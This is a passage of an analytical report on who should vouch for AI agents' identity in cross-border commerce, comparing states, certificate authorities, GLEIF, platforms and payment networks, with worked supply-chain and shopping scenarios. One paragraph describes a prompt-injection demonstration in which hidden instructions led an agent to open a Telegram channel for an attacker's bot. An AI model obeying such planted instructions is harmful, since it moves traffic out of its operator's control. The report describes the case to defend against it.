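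Trust anchors mostly have no such duty. The main exception is again in the EU, where cybersecurity law requires trust service providers to report a significant incident that affects their service within 24 hours. They must also tell their customers where appropriate. If a thief stole a German issuer's key, the manufacturer might get a warning. The supplier in Singapore might hear nothing, because it relies on the issuer's credentials without being its customer.

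Until the law changes, firms have to create the duty by agreement. Reid and colleagues recommend that members of a shared environment make incident reporting mandatory and agree in advance on a joint response. They see no forum on the open internet where operators could do this, and no legal protection for those who act jointly. A federation can provide the forum, and its membership contract can provide at least some of the legal protection.

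An anchor could do more than it does now to warn those affected, because it sometimes knows who they are. The record of live status checks, which Let's Encrypt saw as a privacy problem, is the best available list of possible victims after a theft. The issuer could keep the list encrypted, open it only when it revokes a credential for suspected theft, and write to every firm on it. It is hard to decide how long to keep the list. Thirty days would limit the intrusion but could be too short, since the police in Philadelphia waited 81 days to hear about their tip.

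## Choosing the anchor

An issuer that warns victims, revokes credentials within minutes and pays for its mistakes needs staff, money and an address where it can be served with court papers. Seven kinds of organization could fill this role: states, certificate authorities, a registry of legal entities such as GLEIF, cloud and AI platforms, payment networks, industry consortia, and each operator for its own agents.

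### What the candidates know and whom they can exclude

| Candidate | What it already knows | Whom it can exclude | Who could sue it | Where its word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Which companies are on its register and who its residents are | Its own companies, and foreign ones from its customs and public contracts | Anyone its courts will hear | At home, and abroad by agreement |
| Certificate authority | Who controls a domain, and sometimes which company | Its customers | Its customers; relying parties up to a low cap, if at all | In software that lists its root |
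| GLEIF | Which companies hold an LEI and who owns them | Issuers, and through them their customers | Its issuers; others would have to prove carelessness | With receivers that install its key |
| Cloud or AI platform | Which account runs an agent, and often which model | Its customers | Its customers, within its terms of service | In its own products and at partners |
| Payment network | Which bank, shop and card are behind a payment | Agents, shops and banks on its network | Mostly its member banks | Wherever shops take its cards |
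| Industry consortium | Which firms are members and how they trade | Its members | Its members, if the rules allow | Among its members |
| Operator | Its own agents, their keys and their mandates | Its own agents | Anyone its agents deal with | With firms that already know it |

All seven also have something to gain. A state wants to collect taxes, enforce sanctions and see who trades in its economy. Its citizens can vote the government out, but a supplier in Singapore has no say in how Germany uses that power. GLEIF would collect fees from more companies. Agents would be a new market for certificate authorities at a time when Google is closing public website certificates to software that makes calls. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a version of the web's certificate format for agents. It is an individual draft at the IETF, and a common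 format would not give the US carrier a reason to install any particular authority's root.

A platform profits when customers build their agents on it and stay, and it often holds the agents' signing keys. GLEIF's contributors point out that whoever holds the keys is the party that a government can compel or a thief can compromise. If the German manufacturer hosts its agents with an American cloud company, an American court could order that company to stop them, even though the manufacturer's identity comes from a German register.

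Payment networks earn money on purchases, so they want agents to buy through them. A consortium answers to its members, and established members may want to keep a cheaper rival out. An operator wants everyone to accept its agents, so it is an unreliable source on how they behave.

A candidate is most reliable on facts it needs for its own business, because a mistake hurts it too. The carrier should therefore be wary of a candidate that offers to vouch for everything.

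### Anchors that platforms and payment networks already run

Several candidates already serve as trust anchors. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives each agent an entry in the operator's company directory alongside employees, so an administrator can limit what the agent can access or switch it off. Another firm that uses Entra can choose to accept these agents, but a carrier without it needs a separate arrangement.

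Web Bot Auth, a proposed IETF standard, is more open. It defines a common format for requests that an agent signs with a key published on its operator's website, so the operator is the anchor for the key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025, and anyone with a domain can do the same. But most shops don't check signatures themselves. Many rely on Cloudflare or Akamai to filter out unwelcome traffic before it reaches their websites. The default settings at those companies will largely determine which signers get through, much as Chrome's list determines which certificate authorities matter.

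Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, on the same signature standard. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a way for shops to recognize "Visa-approved AI agents", which makes Visa the trust anchor for the agent. Visa approves an agent and lists it in a directory. The agent signs its requests to shops. The shop, or Cloudflare or Akamai on its behalf, checks the signature and decides what the agent may see and buy. At payment, the shop relies on the cardholder's bank, which uses a passkey, a login key stored on a phone or computer, to confirm that the cardholder authorized the purchase.

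Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from 2025, gives the agent a token that replaces the card number. The service opened in Australia in January 2026 to holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. Reid and colleagues report that the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase. This would save an investigator a step in a dispute.

Both networks have processed agent purchases in production since December 2025, according to GLEIF's contributors. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were buying from independent European merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers, for customers of more than 30 banks. Visa's head of product in Europe said that "a couple of marquee merchants" there had fully integrated the protocol (Payment Expert, 2026). PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026)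 reports that by late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months. So banks and AI companies have joined faster than shops, and shoppers have been the slowest, since the volume of agent purchases is still low, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026).

Visa sees more promise in payments between businesses. In October Visa (2026) announced a pilot with BILL and Billtrust, whose software handles bills that companies owe and are owed. Agents in the pilot carry out transactions for buyers and suppliers that use different platforms, much like the payment step of the bearings order.

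Payments are also made without any approved agents. GLEIF's contributors cite about 3.1 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain in the 30 days to May 29, 2026, totaling about $1.2 million, or an average of 39 cents each.

### How the arrangements compare

A candidate can take part in more than one arrangement. Visa runs a hierarchy when it approves agents, but it would be one authority among several if shops accepted Mastercard's approvals on the same terms. The comparison below draws on systems built for websites, companies, universities and email, so it is only a rough guide to how each would work for agents.

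| | Hierarchy | Federation | Web of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Web: hundreds of millions of certificates. vLEI: nine issuers | eduGAIN: 83 federations, about 10,000 entries | PGP: about 45,000 keys in the connected core |
| Vetting | Consistent but narrow: control of a domain, or legal existence | Uneven: 100% of US universities list a security contact, 8.8% of British ones | Depends on each person who vouches; fake ratings are cheap |
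| Liability | Low caps or none on the web; no stated amount for the vLEI | Usually none; in the EU, qualified providers must disprove fault | Nobody obvious to sue |
| Recognition abroad | Software makers and contracts decide; the vLEI lacks a statutory basis | By law within the EU; elsewhere, among members only | Each receiver decides |
| Speed of revocation | Minutes to hours after the issuer acts | Up to a week in the standard's example, unless the receiver fetches new statements | Whenever each receiver refreshes its copy |
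| Tracing | To a domain or company; the root cannot demand trading logs | To a member; the rules can require logs, though 41% of eduGAIN's contacts missed a seven-day test | To a key, and often no further |
| Damage if the anchor fails | Everyone below the root; on the web, any domain | One member or body if receivers enforce name constraints; everyone if the operator's key leaks | Those who rely on that person |

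Federations produced both the best and the worst results because their members write the rules. A group that chooses a federation should spend most of its effort on the membership contract. A group considering a hierarchy should mainly check whether the one narrow fact it certifies is the fact the receiver needs. A web of trust works between firms that know each other but does little for strangers.

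### A procedure in four steps

The first step is to find out who makes the rules where the two agents meet. Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute, distinguish three settings, based on the two agents in the system that share the least governance. In the first, one organization governs every agent. In the second, several organizations deploy agents under shared rules, written jointly by the participants or set by a mediator such as a marketplace. In the third, the agents meet in the open, where nobody governs.

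If one organization governs all the agents, its own identity provider is the anchor, and no further choice is needed. If several organizations follow shared rules, the natural anchor is the body that maintains those rules, since it can suspend a member that breaks them. If the organizations share no rules, no anchor covers everyone, and whoever receives a request should plan for a hostile caller.

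A firm chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy an agent, but the agent can end up working outside it. A seller's agent inside a marketplace might send a purchasing agent a link and suggest finishing the deal elsewhere, where the marketplace's rules no longer apply. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. In a demonstration they describe, the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel that let an attacker's bot send messages over Telegram. A firm that relies on shared rules should therefore let its agents connect only to a list of approved addresses.

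Next come the stakes. A check is worth making if

chance that the claim is false × loss if it is false > cost of the check

If one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, the expected loss on an average x402 payment of 39 cents is 0.04 cents, so a check that costs a cent isn't worth it. At the same rate, the expected loss on a €50,000 order is €50. But an agent that makes 5,000 payments of 39 cents a minute spends $1,950 a minute, so the loss in the formula should be the most that a caller can cost before somebody notices.

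Higher stakes also call for fresher evidence. GLEIF's contributors estimate that software can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond from stored data, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch everything again. They also roughly estimate that agents might make 28 million American card payments a day for things like groceries and rides. Verifying those payments from stored data would keep less than one server busy, while fetching everything each time would take thousands of servers. A receiver can reasonably use stored data for quotes and small purchases and save live checks for actions it can't undo.

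The third step is to ask whether the parties share a legal order. Two EU firms can use a qualified provider. The manufacturer and the supplier in Singapore need a contract or membership rules that set out which signatures count and who hears disputes. If the receiver is a foreign customs office, its list of accepted issuers determines the anchor.

Finally, the receiver decides whether one anchor is enough. Different claims may need different anchors, but using two anchors for the same claim can raise or lower the risk. Suppose each has a 1% chance in a given year of certifying an impostor as the manufacturer, and the two fail independently. A supplier that accepts either one faces a risk of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If it requires both, the risk is 0.01², or 0.01%, but an outage at either one stops the order. So the supplier could accept either for a price quote and require both for an unusually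 large order. Two issuers that rely on the same company register would not fail independently, because they would share its errors.

### Forty firms in one supply chain

Suppose the manufacturer, the supplier and 38 other firms want their agents to trade. Linking every pair would take 780 key exchanges, but most pairs in a supply chain never deal with each other. If each firm has five partners, 100 exchanges are enough, and the firms could manage without an outside anchor. The firms need one if their partners change often or if they want common rules for losses, logs and incidents.

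In that case they should form a federation, run by an association that all 40 own with one vote each. Having the largest buyer run it would be cheaper, since it already has contracts with many of the others, but that buyer could learn who else its suppliers sell to and, during price negotiations, threaten to expel them.

The association would publish a signed list with each member's legal name, LEI, domain and incident address. It would take the company details from national registers and LEI records, and confirm that each company controls its domain. A list of 40 entries is small enough for members' software to download every five minutes, so an expelled firm would lose access within five minutes. The group could postpone the more elaborate chains of OpenID Federation until it grows. Each member would sign keys and mandates for its own agents, and the software would reject any agent outside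 the signer's domain.

GLEIF's contributors suggest a practical way to add evidence of what an agent is running. The operator signs data that its cloud provider already supplies, such as which software image is in use. The cloud provider's own signature would be stronger evidence, but the provider would first have to join GLEIF's program as an issuer.

The membership contract should make signatures binding between members, set how long members keep logs and who may see them, allow a period for cancelling orders, and state how much the association pays if it lists an impostor. If checks and insurance cost $500 a year per firm, as supposed earlier, the 40 firms would pay $20,000 a year. This wouldn't cover a full-time employee, so the association would probably have to hire an existing issuer or industry body.

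The carrier serves hundreds of supply chains and won't want to join a federation for each. It could instead accept the manufacturer's LEI, backed by a vLEI or a signature from a known domain, and ask firms it doesn't know to pay in advance. If Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust succeeds, smaller members could use a similar service for payments, but the service would not give anyone the right to see the carrier's logs. Long-standing partners should also exchange keys directly as a fallback.

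### Shopping agents that buy abroad

A shopper in Spain asks her agent to find hiking boots for under €150, and the best pair is at a shop in Canada. The shopper and the shop have no contract with each other, but each has one with a bank, and both banks follow the same card network's rules, so the purchase has shared rules and a mediator. The stakes are low and nobody will sue in a foreign court over a €140 pair of boots, but the card rules offer some recourse.

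The payment network is the best anchor here. Visa already operates in more than 200 countries and territories, and its rules bind the banks on both sides. The shopper's bank can vouch for her, the network for the agent, and the shop's bank for the shop. The Canadian shop needs her legal name only if delivery requires it. The network should also give the agent a different identifier at each shop, to meet Flanagan's privacy objection.

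The arrangement is weakest when the agent buys the wrong boots, because Visa's rules treat the purchase as the shopper's own. A consumer regulator could require the agent's provider to pay if a purchase breaks a limit that the shopper signed. The provider is better placed to prevent such purchases, because it can enforce a price limit in ordinary code and she can't inspect the agent. Providers might react by asking her to confirm more purchases, which is a minor inconvenience when she is buying boots. If she makes a vague request and gets an ugly pair, she should bear the loss, as she would if she had sent a friend to the shop.

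A shop should accept approvals from at least two networks, so that one network's refusal doesn't keep an agent out everywhere. If the agent pays in stablecoins instead, the shopper may have no way to reverse the payment, so she should limit its spending to an amount she can afford to lose.

### An unknown agent on the open web

Suppose someone runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on a home computer, and the agent asks the US carrier for a freight quote. It presents no credential, or one from an issuer the carrier has never heard of. Nobody governs both the carrier and the person running the agent, and none of the seven candidates in the table can vouch for the agent without first learning who runs it.

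The carrier shouldn't try to identify the agent at this point, because a quote is public information and the agent looks much like any other visitor. The carrier can limit how many requests it answers per hour and treat all text from the agent as untrusted data. Reid and colleagues recommend a related approach for a firm's own agents in the open, giving them narrow goals and few tools so that a hostile counterparty can't make them do much harm.

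If the agent wants to book, the carrier can ask for evidence that suits the order. Payment in advance is enough for a small parcel. An order on credit needs a person or company to invoice, so the agent's owner has to show a company credential, a state identity wallet or a bank's confirmation. The carrier then knows who will pay. It still doesn't know what software the agent runs, but it doesn't need to for a parcel. It has to check what is in the parcel, as it would for any customer.

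Signed requests would help honest owners who return, because the carrier can raise an agent's limits after ten paid bookings made with the same key from the owner's domain. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes a federated registry for such agents, with tools that enroll an agent through a security chip. If a registry allowed one identity per chip, a fraudster would need another chip for each false identity, which would make Sybil attacks more expensive. But a chip identifies a machine, so the carrier would still have nobody to bill.

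### The case for one free public issuer

Let's Encrypt suggests a more ambitious answer for home users. Before it opened in 2015, many small websites went without encryption because certificates cost money and took effort. By early 2020, Let's Encrypt was supplying free certificates to nearly 192 million websites with 13 staff and a budget of about $3.35 million, less than two cents per site. The share of web pages that browsers loaded over encrypted connections had risen from about 58% to 81% in under three years.

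With a public issuer for agents, receivers would install one key, and a workshop or a hobbyist would get the same credential as Walmart. No company could withhold the credential to protect its own products. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could run the issuer.

The analogy fails on cost, though. Let's Encrypt is cheap because a program can confirm control of a domain in seconds. An agent issuer that checked only domain control would add little to what signed requests under Web Bot Auth already provide. One that checked legal identity would have to examine documents. If that cost $5 per operator and ten million operators applied, the total would be $50 million, about 15 times Let's Encrypt's 2020 budget, not counting any claims from people who relied on a false credential.

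Let's Encrypt has never been the only certificate issuer. Browser makers can remove it from their lists, and a site it refuses can get a certificate elsewhere. If agents had only one issuer, an operator it refused would have nowhere else to go, and other states would object to whichever country hosted the issuer.

The passport model, in which company registers sign for their own companies, could provide much of the benefit more cheaply. A register already has the company on record, so signing a credential would cost little beyond confirming that the request comes from the company. GLEIF's issuers could serve companies whose registers don't take part. A free public issuer would then only need to give credentials to people who run agents at home and have no domain, which would be a smaller and cheaper task. These credentials would prove only that the same key is being used again, so receivers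 should keep these agents' limits low.

### The case for leaving it to the platforms

Platforms and payment networks have customers, fraud teams and money, and they have moved quickly. Visa's protocol was handling live purchases at independent European shops nine months after its launch. Central control also helps in an emergency, as it did in the Drift theft. A platform can change its rules next month if agents change, while a law written in 2026 might prescribe a design that is out of date by the time it takes effect.

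This is a good argument for letting them vouch for purchases that run over their own systems, where they see the transaction and can reverse it or pay for it. It is much weaker for identity in general, because of lock-in. If a platform issues the only identity an agent has, an operator that leaves the platform loses the name its partners know it by, along with its record. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) calls the competition among agent protocols a "land grab". Edwards runs two identity companies and so is one of the competitors, but Reid and colleagues also warn of vendor lock-in and find that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting the vendors' identity systems.

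Competition may not solve this. GLEIF's contributors cite reports from June 2026 that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard are working on a joint stablecoin platform, which would reduce fragmentation but concentrate control. Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, wrote for the World Economic Forum that no single company can vouch for the other side of every agent transaction, and "no single company should try to". His alliance hosts the shared standards he recommends, but his point holds regardless of that interest.

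Keeping identity separate from approval avoids lock-in. The manufacturer would hold its own domain, LEI and signing keys, and a platform would add a signed approval that refers to them. If the manufacturer left the platform, it would lose the approval but keep its identity. A firm can test a platform's offer by asking whether its agents could leave and be trading under the same identity within days.

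Small operators have a different problem, because a platform has little reason to approve an agent that earns it nothing. The OpenID Foundation's group expects large organizations to run their own anchors and small ones to use somebody else's as a service. That is reasonable if a small operator can choose between several services, but it has no choice when most shops use the same approval list by default. Regulators should require the owner of such a list to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time, give reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. Shops and carriers should also accept unlisted agents, with low limits.

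Platforms will object that published criteria help fraudsters and that a small operator costs as much to vet as a large one. They could publish what an applicant must prove but keep their fraud signals secret. They could also vet lightly if the approval covers only small amounts, since a workshop approved for $500 a day can do limited damage before someone notices.

These conditions are easiest to impose while agents make few purchases. Shikiar recalls that the US card industry replaced magnetic stripes with chips only after years of heavy fraud. By then, the switch meant replacing hundreds of millions of cards and the terminals that read them.
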